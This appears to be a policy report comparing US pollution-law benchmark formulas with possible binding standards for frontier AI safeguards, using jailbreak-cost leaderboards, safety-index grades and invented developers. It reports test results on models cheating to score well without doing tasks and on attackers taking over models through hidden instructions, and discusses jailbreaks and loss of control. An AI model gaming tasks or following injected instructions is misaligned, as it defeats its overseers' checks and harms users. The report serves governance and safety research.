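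Developers would also file a confidential report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and another within four business days of any major change. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up AI development so much that the standards could not keep pace. If a model posed a danger the standards had not anticipated, senior officials could order its developer to stop work on it or withdraw it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. States could pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal rules would not make a company immune from lawsuits.

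Critics of ARI's proposal would probably say that it gives one agency a great deal of discretion, and the history of pollution law supports them. EPA's floors were strict largely because Congress chose the benchmark itself and set a number that environmental groups could enforce in court. Nobody could sue the regulator ARI proposes for averaging the wrong companies. But the rule against lowering the floor is specific enough for a court to enforce if the first standards are clear.

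### When a rival's weaker safeguards lower a company's own

Until a regulator sets a floor, the level of protection depends on what developers promise, and some of those promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will use before release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It said it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

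Suppose one developer's filters stop 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops 60 percent. Anyone the first company turns away can go to the second, so its extra strictness prevents less harm than before. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first company could cut its rate to 80 percent and still be more protective than its rival. A third company could then compare itself with these two and relax its filters as well. A best-performer standard would instead push the weaker developers toward 99 percent.

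Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed in a similar direction. It used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment for when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company can still do more than its policy requires. Amodei said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making sure the model behaves as its developer intends).

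The argument for such clauses is serious, because if a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable models. Amodei also argues that stopping is infeasible because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build advanced AI first. But the argument applies better to weapons, where a person who wants help can switch to a rival's model, than to loss of control, since a model that escapes its own developer is just as dangerous when a rival is also careless, and probably more so.

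A binding law would remove much of the reason for these clauses, at least among the companies it covers, because a rival could no longer gain by doing less. The current state laws do not do this because they let developers weaken their frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer that does so must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. According to ARI, all three leading developers have dropped or sidestepped their own safety promises in the last two years, and no outside rule prevented it.

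### Federal legislation after the November elections

By December 2026 Congress had not passed any of these bills. In September Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said it could join a larger package eligible for a House vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

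Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The July version would bar states from adding duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would probably also block much of what California's experts recommended in November. Politico reported that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could set stricter rules. The new version would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI models.

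Other members are also writing bills. On November 19, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. That would put her idea of NIST standards at the center of the Senate's work on AI. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding standards written by the government, not by AI companies.

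President Trump has opposed binding AI rules and can veto whatever passes. Democrats will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin judges that an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that an override would be hard without weakening the rules. The likelier route may be to attach narrower measures to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. His example of a measure with support in both parties is a requirement that companies secure their model weights against theft by foreign governments before training more powerful models.

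## What would each formula require of frontier AI developers?

None of the AI laws and bills copies EPA's formulas. To use one of them, a regulator would first have to rank developers by how well their safeguards work, as EPA ranks plants by their emissions. Testers have begun to produce numbers that a regulator could use to rank safeguards against misuse, but hardly any such numbers exist for security against theft or control over AI agents.

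### Measuring safeguards in hours and dollars

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of what gets through. A jailbreak is a way around these defenses, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Testers can measure how many hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. More hours mean a stronger safeguard, so a higher number is better, unlike with emissions.

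The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers two years of testing. In one comparison, experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that would get one leading system to answer forbidden requests about biology, and more than seven hours to find one for another released six months later. The institute also found large differences among recently released systems, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the gap. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

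The institute used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents to test whether more capable models are harder to fool. A model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. This conclusion helps the case for a best-performer rule. Brick makers could complain that the cleanest kilns happened to be near cleaner clay, but a developer can't easily blame weak filters on its location.

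The institute doesn't name the companies, and it did not design the report to compare them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, does name them. In July 2026 it ran the same set of attacks against four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results:

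| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 249 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 448 | $58 |

FAR.AI used 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The expert-guided attacks produced 385 and 231, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Grok did worse both times, but the size of the gap depended on the method. A correct ranking is enough to find the best developer, but a regulator calculating an average also needs to measure the gaps between developers accurately.

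According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), every weakness that FAR.AI found involves a type of attack that developers already know how to defend against. FAR.AI has therefore published a minimum standard, which lists attacks that any frontier model should withstand and relies only on defenses that some developer already uses. This resembles a BAT limit that combines different plants' best results, but it is a pass-or-fail list, so it needs no average.

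### Problems that EPA doesn't have with paper mills

FAR.AI's figures for the two strongest models are only lower bounds, because its search found nothing. The average of the four costs in the table is therefore at least $7,184, and almost all of that comes from the two models whose true costs are unknown. If those costs were $100,000 each, the average would be about $50,000. A regulator could set the limit at the most its testers can measure, much as EPA does for emissions too low to detect, but the limit would then depend as much on the testers' budget as on the developers' safeguards.

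Safeguards and attacks also change faster than a mill's equipment. In 2026 the UK institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that covered malicious cyber requests. OpenAI then updated its defenses, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier version. Unlike pollutants, attackers adapt, so a safeguard that withstands 10 hours of attack this year may withstand fewer next year even if its developer leaves it unchanged.

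A company may also offer the same model with different safeguards, such as strict filters for the public and looser ones for selected researchers. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. It recommends that developers report results on shared tests for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model. Under a best-performer rule, it is therefore unclear whether the "plant" is the company, the model or the version that a particular customer uses.

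A company could also score well if its model refuses too much, and a model that refuses to discuss biology at all might even rank first. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, a set of tests for national security risks, measures both how often a model gives harmful answers and how often it withholds useful ones. The GovAI report recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. In many industries, EPA measures pollution per ton of product, so a mill can't improve its ranking by making less paper. A ranking of AI safeguards would need a similar way to account for useful answers withheld.

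The number of hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model would not measure harm, even if it were counted perfectly. The UK institute cautions that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. It also expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to find a comparable jailbreak.

A regulator with legal powers could probably manage most of these problems by choosing the testers, giving every developer the same test in the same month, and keeping the results confidential. EPA did something similar in 2010 when it ordered power plants to conduct new tests.

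### Theft and loss of control

Companies are much harder to rank on security against theft, because they rarely disclose what they do. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators, leaves out their spending on protecting model weights. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true.

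Outsiders can assess only what companies claim. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines several such claims. Anthropic said its weights were "highly protected" against most attackers, including organized crime groups and corporate spies, but its standard did not cover some insiders. The post's author thought this protection, if real, was adequate for the models of the time. The author considered level three security appropriate, on a scale that goes up to five, but wrote that real assurance would take level five. The author also argued that even a safety-focused company should not adopt level five unilaterally, partly because it would face pressure from less careful rivals.

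If that is right, a best-performer rule has a serious weakness here. The leader's security would be low because it has to compete with companies that spend less, and the law would then require that same level of everyone. The standard could stay low even after the law removed the competitive pressure that caused it.

Security levels also come in whole steps, so an average may not correspond to anything a company can build. If five developers were at levels 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the mean would be 2.8 and the median would be 3. A regulator could use the median, as EPA did for chemical storage tanks.

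For loss of control, the *AI Safety Index* has a section on preparedness for extreme risks from future systems. One of its four indicators covers the monitoring and control of models that a company uses internally. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ for the section, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. Each grade is an average of letter grades from a panel of experts, who could weight the indicators as they liked. A court would probably be uneasy about enforcing a standard based on these averages, but they are still informative, because a duty to match the leaders' practice won't protect people very well if that practice deserves only a D+.

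The panel also gave overall scores on a scale where 4 is an A:

| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The best performer scores 2.66, the best five average 1.83, and the median is 0.88. These scores cover many things besides safeguards, such as military contracts and whistleblower protection, so they would make a poor legal benchmark.

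Another comparison covers only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A regulator could learn from it what the best framework contains, but not how well any company's safeguards work, just as a review of paper mills' wastewater plans would not show what the mills discharge.

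Tests of how AI agents behave come closer to measuring results. In December 2026, the company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 tests, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures how often a model cheats to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Another measures how often attackers can take over a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that test, at 2.3 percent, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent.

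One Google model is the best on one test and a different Google model is among the worst on the other, so a regulator would have to decide which of a company's models to count. Because the models are different, the results don't prove that Google is good at one safeguard and bad at another. The tests also measure how a model behaves, not whether its developer's monitoring would catch the behavior in time.

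### Eight invented developers

Misuse safeguards are the easiest case, so the formulas are easiest to try there. Assume that a regulator has solved the problems of measurement and knows how many hours experts need to defeat each developer's safeguards. The eight companies and all their results are invented:

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours withstood | 40 | 24 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

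Eight is a realistic size for the group. The *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted 12 that had published such a policy. All three numbers are below 30, so the Clean Air Act's best-five rule would apply.

| Benchmark level | Required hours | Developers that already comply | Required hours if A leaves | Required hours if A improves to 80 |
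|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer | 40 | 1 of 8 | 24 | 80 |
| Average of the best three | 26.7 | 1 of 8 | 16.7 | 40 |
| Average of the best four | 22.5 | 2 of 8 | 14 | 32.5 |
| Average of the best five | 19.2 | 2 of 8 | 11.8 | 27.2 |
| Median | 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 | 8 |

A BAT limit based on a single company would require 40 hours. A BPT limit would depend on how many companies the regulator counted as the best. If it counted three, B would fail with its 24 hours. If it also counted D, which has less than half of B's protection, B would pass. The 23 percent that EPA used for the chemical industry would mean counting two companies, for a limit of 32 hours.

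Under the air rule for small categories, five of the eight companies count as "best performers," including E, which is worse than the median. Their average is still well above the median because A and B are so far ahead. In an industry of 29 plants, the same rule would pick roughly the top sixth.

If a lawmaker copied the 12 percent but left out the rule for small categories, the limit could fall when a developer with no safeguards entered the market. Twelve percent of eight developers is 0.96, which rounds up to one company, so the limit would be 40 hours. Twelve percent of nine is 1.08. Under EPA's practice of rounding up, that becomes two companies, and the limit would fall to 32 hours.

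Attackers can choose among the eight models, and at the start they need only half an hour to get past the safeguards on H's, so a laggard's compliance matters more here than it does for most pollution. If D's time rose from 10 hours to 40 while H's stayed the same, an attacker who knew about H would be no worse off. Even the median standard would raise the weakest model's time from half an hour to 8 hours, but only if the regulator could make H comply.

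### One company's share of the benchmark

In an industry with several hundred plants, one closure barely changes the average of the top 12 percent. Among eight developers, losing the leader changes the result of every formula except the median by nearly 40 percent. Developer A, the leader, might merge with another company, drop below the law's spending threshold, or stop offering its model to outsiders.

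If A leaves, averaging helps little: the best-performer limit falls by 40 percent and the best-five limit by 39 percent. A contributes 40 of the 96 hours in the group of five, and its replacement, F, contributes only three. The median falls by 25 percent. Averages are steadier when the leaders are close together, but the available evidence suggests that AI developers are not.

A can also raise the requirement for everyone. If its safeguards improve to 80 hours, the best-five limit rises from 19.2 to 27.2, and B falls out of compliance without having changed anything. Under the best-performer standard, all seven of A's rivals would have to double what they had just achieved. Whether that is unreasonable depends on how A improved. If A published a method that others can copy cheaply, the higher limit spreads a good idea quickly. If A's method relies on equipment or staff that its rivals can't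 get, they may have to withdraw their models.

The best-five limit also rises gradually if a regulator recalculates it often. Suppose that after the first limit of 19.2 hours, C through H improve just enough to comply, while A and B stay where they are. The best five now withstand 40, 24, 19.2, 19.2 and 19.2 hours, which average 24.3, so B no longer complies. If everyone again improves just enough to comply, the next limit is 27.5. The limit keeps rising toward 40 in this way, even though no developer has done better than A did at the start.

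Under the Clean Air Act this doesn't happen, because courts have let EPA review a limit without recalculating the floor. An AI law that required a new calculation for every generation of models would make the limit rise, but A could largely prevent this by relaxing its safeguards beforehand. If A had relaxed them to 19.2 hours before the second calculation, the new limit would have been only 20.2 hours.

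The four companies with the highest scores in the *AI Safety Index* have already retreated from promises. The index reports that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, have weakened or dropped pledges to stop on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary system starting to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. Four companies' overall grades fell from the index's previous edition and one rose. Changes in the panel could partly explain the changes in grades, but the weaker pledges are on the record.

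A legal benchmark tied to the leaders' current promises would therefore have become weaker just as their models became more capable. In the hypothetical industry, if A dropped from 40 hours to 20, the best-performer limit would fall to B's 24 hours and the best-five limit to 15.2 hours.

A regulator could keep the benchmark from falling by counting safeguards that a company has since dropped, as EPA did with Kohler's scrubber. That would work well for a practice such as outside testing, which a company either did or did not do. It works less well for expert hours, because A's 40 hours measured its safeguards against the attacks that experts knew at the time.

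### Who gains by hiding what

A best-performer rule gives A the incentive Ackerman and Stewart described, which is to hide a better control. Each hour of protection that A reveals beyond B's 24 raises the best-performer limit by an hour and the best-five limit by only 12 minutes, and leaves the median limit unchanged. If A showed the regulator only 24 hours of protection, the best-performer limit would be 24 hours and the best-five limit would be 16 hours.

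A has to weigh this against the benefit of burdening its rivals, since it already meets a limit of 40 hours and the other seven would have to spend money to reach it. But developers release new models often, and a filter that withstands 40 hours on this year's model may withstand fewer on a more capable one. A would be setting a minimum for its own future models, like a company with many plants. Customers who care about security would reward A for publishing a high number, though, so the net effect is uncertain.

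A formula would worsen an existing secrecy problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how confidentiality agreements prevent outside researchers who find a jailbreak from publishing it. The companies then assess the findings themselves and have a reason to play down their severity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose work suffers from these agreements, so he has an interest in changing them. Today, a company that plays down a jailbreak is protecting only its reputation. Under a binding limit of 19.2 hours, a company whose safeguards failed after 12 hours would also be admitting a violation if it disclosed the failure.

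A gains from understating its result, while C and D gain from overstating theirs and might each report 20 hours when the true figures are 16 and 10. If the regulator accepted both reports, the best-five limit would rise from 19.2 to 22 hours, and B would come closer to failing. Self-reported data could therefore push the limit in either direction, and nobody outside the companies would know which.

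Under the median standard, A has no reason to hide anything, because its result doesn't affect the limit as long as it stays in the top half. It also has no legal reason to stay at 40 hours. D and E determine the median, and each hour either one loses lowers the median by half an hour until one of them changes places with a third company.

A small group can also cooperate more easily. Five companies that meet at the same conferences could agree to reveal only three-quarters of what they can do, which would cut the best-five limit to 14.4 hours. The owners of the 130 coal units on which EPA based its particle limit could not practically have made such an agreement. If a regulator ran its own tests, companies would find it much harder to exaggerate or conceal what they can do, though a company could still delay introducing a better safeguard until after the tests.

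### The allowance for bad days

If the regulator also used EPA's upper prediction limit, it would subtract the allowance for variability instead of adding it, because higher numbers are better for safeguards. The best five developers have a mean of 19.2 and a variance of 181.2. With five results, 99 percent confidence and three future tests, the formula gives:

19.2 − 3.747 × √(181.2 × (1/5 + 1/3)) = 19.2 − 36.8 = −17.6 hours

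The limit is below zero, so a company with no safeguards would comply. A simple version of EPA's formula for lopsided results, which uses the logarithms of the hours, gives a limit of about 2.1 hours, which F passes with three. The limit is now weaker than the median, although the 19.2-hour average behind it looked demanding. Lowering the confidence level in the first formula to 90 percent raises its limit to 4.1 hours, which E still passes.

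NACAA's objection to EPA's boiler limits applies even more strongly to frontier AI developers, because they differ so much that nearly all of the allowance comes from those differences.

A regulator could avoid the problem by testing each developer many times. Suppose experts test A three times and need 34, 40 and 46 hours. The mean is still 40, but with so few results the limit for the best performer falls to 5.9 hours. With nine tests and the same variance, the limit is 28.4 hours. Those nine tests would take about 360 expert hours, which is cheap for companies that spend billions of dollars on training. Keeping the tests independent would be harder, because a team that knows how an earlier team succeeded will probably be faster. The regulator would need new experts each time, and there may not be many.

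The Clean Water Act's method has the same problem. If a regulator divided A's 40 hours by the variability factors that EPA used for the chemical industry, the best-performer limit could be from 2.5 to 32.8 hours.

It is also less clear that AI developers deserve such an allowance. A mill's bad day adds a little to the year's pollution, and the river may recover, but an attacker who gets past a safeguard once may already have what they need. A retest, which air regulators ordinarily allow, would protect careful developers from an unlucky result without loosening the limit.

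### Open models and the fight over groups

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. The UK institute found these open-weight models particularly hard to protect against misuse, because a developer can't monitor or repair copies that other people run. If F, G and H, the three weakest companies, all published their weights, they would ask the regulator for a subcategory of their own.

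If the open-weight companies got their own subcategory, the best-five limit for the other companies would stay at 19.2 hours. The open-weight group has only three members, so all three would count as best performers, and their limit would be their average of 1.5 hours. F already meets that limit, and attackers would still have easy targets to choose from. Without the subcategory, all three companies would have to reach 19.2 hours, which may be impossible while they keep publishing their weights.

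The Clean Water Act cases support either answer, since sulfite paper mills got their own groups but chemical plants with waste stabilization ponds did not. Publishing the weights resembles a different way of making the product, like the sulfite process, because it has benefits such as letting outside researchers study a model. It also resembles a worse way of treating waste, like the ponds, because it removes some of the product's safeguards. For F, G and H, the choice between these two descriptions makes a difference of 17.7 hours, far more than the choice between averaging the best four companies and the best five.

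## Which benchmark level suits which AI safeguard duty?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply BPT, BAT or MACT to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) comes closest. It suggests that federal agencies hold companies to binding standards, which could draw on the best practices in companies' own commitments. Such standards would still need a rule about whose practice counts. This report's matches between pollution standards and AI duties below are therefore its own reasoning, and no regulator or court has tried them.

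The right benchmark level differs by duty, mostly because each kind of harm happens differently. A limit at or near the best performer's level suits misuse filters. Security for model weights probably needs a level above anything developers do now. No formula is ready for monitoring AI agents, so a regulator would have to start by judging each company's safeguards directly.

### Harm that adds up and harm that enters at the weakest point

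Suppose four paper mills each discharge 10 tons of BOD a year into the same lake. If three of them halve their discharge, the lake receives 25 tons a year instead of 40 and is cleaner, even though the fourth mill has done nothing.

Suppose four developers offer equally capable models, and an expert needs 10 hours to get past the filters on any of them. Three developers raise that to 20 hours. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can go to the fourth and still needs only 10. The three developers' work still helps against attackers who don't know which model is weakest, but a determined attacker will find out.

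This makes exemptions much more harmful in a law against misuse than in pollution law. At the lake, a limit of 5 tons per mill with one mill exempted leaves 25 tons of pollution, less than the 28 tons left by a limit of 7 tons for every mill. With the four developers, a 20-hour minimum with one company exempted lets a determined attacker in after 10 hours, while a 15-hour minimum for everyone keeps that attacker out for 15. Pollution law can allow some variances, subcategories and late deadlines in return for strict limits, but a single one could cancel most of the benefit of a law against misuse. An equally capable model that the law doesn't reach, such as a foreign company's, could do the same.

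A weak filter does little harm, though, if the model behind it can't help cause a catastrophe. Subcategories should therefore depend on what a model can do, not on how its developer distributes it. The open-weight developers F, G and H in the earlier example would get an easier limit only if their models were too weak to help cause a catastrophe.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has some. Together the two models could pose a risk that neither poses alone, but a regulator that graded models one at a time might put both in the group with the easier standard.

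The risk of model theft also depends on the least secure company, but only among those with the best models, because a thief gains less from stealing an inferior one.

Loss of control is more like pollution, because each developer's effort reduces the total risk whatever its rivals do. Suppose that each of eight developers has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of its agents in a seriously harmful way, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is 7.7 percent. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 7.3 percent, and if all eight do, it falls to 3.9 percent. The real chances are unknown, but the pattern holds for any small, independent risks.

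### Sudden failures and outdated methods

A worn-out treatment plant usually lets through a little more pollution each month, whereas an AI system's filter can fail all at once, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

Best-performer standards also spread the leaders' methods. If eight AI developers install the same filter as a result, one jailbreak could defeat all eight filters. Paper mills don't face this risk, because identical equipment at different mills breaks down independently.

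Sharing one filter design is not always worse than using several. Suppose each design has an independent 20 percent chance of failing in a given year. With eight designs, an attacker who needs only one model has an 83 percent chance that at least one filter fails. With a single shared design, the chance is 20 percent. Attackers would concentrate on the shared design and raise its risk, but that risk would have to exceed 83 percent before eight separate designs were safer against this attacker. However, if the shared design failed, customers would have no safe model to switch to. For agents, where harm adds up, sharing a design doesn't change the average number of failures, but they would all happen at once.

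EPA's usual preference for limiting results suits AI because it lets developers use different designs, whereas a list of required methods would push them toward the same one.

Required methods also go out of date. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human feedback. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes newer research suggesting that changing how a model internally represents harmful behavior may work better. A law that had required the older method would have held back the newer one.

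*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026) describes a law that outlasted the technology it was written for. In 1865 Britain required someone with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and capped speeds at four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but the rules later applied to cars weighing about one ton and were not lifted until 1896. A limit on results can also go out of date as attackers improve, but a regulator can fix that by repeating the test and changing a number.

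### How the four models cope

A legislature could copy any of four models from pollution law. The table compares how they handle the problems above and the possibility that even the best developer is unsafe.

| Model | Weakest developer | Shared failure | Aging methods | Best developer still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best, weighed against cost (BPT) | No exemption for firms that can't pay, but a lower limit | Firms can choose different designs | Each new limit needs a new cost comparison | No answer |
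| Floor that ignores cost, then a stricter step (MACT) | No exemption for cost | Firms can choose different designs | The floor stays fixed after the first rule | One risk review within eight years |
| Best performer, if affordable (BAT) | High limit, but some firms can get a weaker one | Firms may have to copy the leader | One better result can justify a new limit | No answer |
| Stricter rule for new models | Older models stay weaker | Flaws built in during training are hard to repair | Each new model gets current methods | Depends on the level chosen |

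### The average of the best, weighed against cost

BPT is stricter with the worst performers than its modest benchmark suggests because, as the crushed stone case showed, a firm that can't afford to meet the limit gets no exception. That is the right rule for harms that can come through whichever developer has the weakest safeguards. BPT also requires regulators to compare cost with benefit, which stops them from demanding heavy spending for a trivial gain.

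Costs and benefits are hard to compare for AI safeguards. EPA divides the cost of treatment by the pounds of pollution removed. A regulator could divide the cost of a better filter by the hours it adds to the time an expert needs to break it, so an upgrade that cost $2 million and added 10 hours would cost $200,000 an hour. But one pound of BOD does roughly as much damage as the next, while the value of an added hour varies greatly. Going from 1 hour to 11 may stop most casual attackers, while going from 100 to 110 may stop nobody. The regulator would need to know how much the upgrade reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate that well.

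*Systemic Regulation of AI* (2024), a law review article, argues that this uncertainty justifies a precautionary "maximin" approach, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, a safeguard's cost hardly matters if leaving it out could lead to disaster. But maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, so it could justify almost any restriction. Senator Muskie's test for BPT is a reasonable compromise. Under it, a regulator rejects a requirement only when its cost is "wholly out of proportion" to the benefit, which can be judged from very rough estimates.

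The larger problem with BPT is how low it sets the limit. Even if every company complies, the weakest safeguard may only just meet it. In the example of eight developers, averaging the best five would let attackers target a 19-hour safeguard, although one company had already shown that 40 hours was possible. BPT therefore suits safeguards against ordinary harms better than safeguards against catastrophe.

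### A floor that ignores cost

MACT's main advantage is the order in which EPA works. EPA says it first looks at what the best performers already do, so that it can cut emissions "in a timely manner," and considers the remaining risk afterward. It can apply the floor without first settling what the benefits are worth. An AI regulator with a small staff could likewise require proven safeguards at once and debate the rest later.

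The formula works badly in an industry this small. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier, so the best five would make up at least half the industry. The allowance for variability could then remove any remaining strictness, as it did for the eight hypothetical developers.

A legislature could keep MACT's two steps without its arithmetic. For example, it could define the floor as every safeguard that at least two developers have used for six months. No company could then raise the floor alone. If the law also counted safeguards that a company had since dropped, as EPA did with Kohler's scrubber, no company could lower the floor by dropping one. Two companies could still agree to hold a safeguard back, but they would have to keep to that agreement while rivals and outside researchers were free to adopt it. This floor suits practices, such as outside testing,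 better than it suits measured results.

Ignoring cost is less harsh for large AI developers than it was for smelters. Schuett and colleagues argue that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can handle uncertain rules because they have millions of customers and very high market values. They can presumably also afford safeguards that a competitor already pays for. Smaller developers may not, and a floor without a cost test would push some of them out of the market.

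### The best performer, if the industry can afford it

When attackers can choose the weakest model, BAT gives the most protection of the three existing standards, because each extra hour its limit requires applies to every model. The UK institute found that safeguards depend mostly on effort and money, which suggests that lagging developers could reach the leader's level. Copying a filtering method should also cost less than building a new treatment plant.

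BAT lets some firms get a variance if they can't afford the limit. An AI law should leave this out, because a developer with a variance could put everyone at risk through its weaker safeguards. A better law would combine BAT's benchmark with BPT's refusal to grant such variances, and set a deadline long enough for the industry as a whole to catch up.

BAT also gives the leader the strongest reason to hide a better safeguard. That would matter a lot in AI, because society depends on developers for new safeguards. Schuett and colleagues point out that these companies employ many of the leading safety researchers and can give them unrestricted access to models. They think requiring particular safety measures would discourage companies from investing in new ones. A limit on results avoids part of this objection because it doesn't prescribe any measure, but under BAT a company that invents a better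 safeguard would still make its own duty stricter.

Testing by the regulator would make safeguards harder to hide. The law could also reward companies that invent better safeguards. The Clean Air Act gave plants that cut toxic emissions early an extra six years under an easier limit. An AI law might let a company that sets a new record keep its old limit for its next two models, while its rivals have to match the record. The company's next model could then have the weakest safeguards on the market, but that risk seems acceptable because a company that has built a better safeguard has little reason to remove it.

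### Tougher rules for new models

Water and air law both set stricter standards for new plants, where good treatment is cheaper to build in. Some AI safeguards are also easier to build in from the start. For example, a developer who wants to remove dangerous material from the training data after training has to train the model again. New models are usually more capable too, so they need stronger safeguards.

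Pollution law has a precedent for requiring methods that few firms use. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which EPA uses mainly for new plants, calls for technology that is "adequately demonstrated." According to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *EPA's Long History of Forward Looking Standards Under Section 111*, courts have accepted since the 1970s that a technology can meet this test before it is widely used. A regulator could use the same test to require a safeguard that has worked in serious trials, even if only one developer, or none, has adopted it.

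The difficulty is deciding which models are new. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers often make models by adjusting or combining existing ones. The rule would be unworkable if every small adjustment counted as a new model, but if only large ones counted, a regulator would have to say in advance which changes were large, even though nobody is sure which technical features create the danger. A developer could also keep updating an "old" model to stay under the easier rule.

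A developer can make a model more capable without changing it. Models like OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reason through a question before they answer, and they do better on many tasks when they reason for longer. A developer could therefore raise the risk from an old model by giving it more time to reason.

To get around the definition, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in their models. Developers would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability, whether or not anyone would call the result a new model. The same decisions could trigger stricter safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers will avoid looking for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under stricter rules, so the regulator would have to do some of the testing itself.

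### Should a regulator judge adequacy directly?

All four models are weak if even the leading developer is careless. *Systemic Regulation of AI* argues that companies in a race have little incentive to be cautious because the rewards for being first are so large. Schuett and colleagues also expect market pressure to make developers underinvest in safety. A benchmark based on such an industry's practices would make that underinvestment the legal standard.

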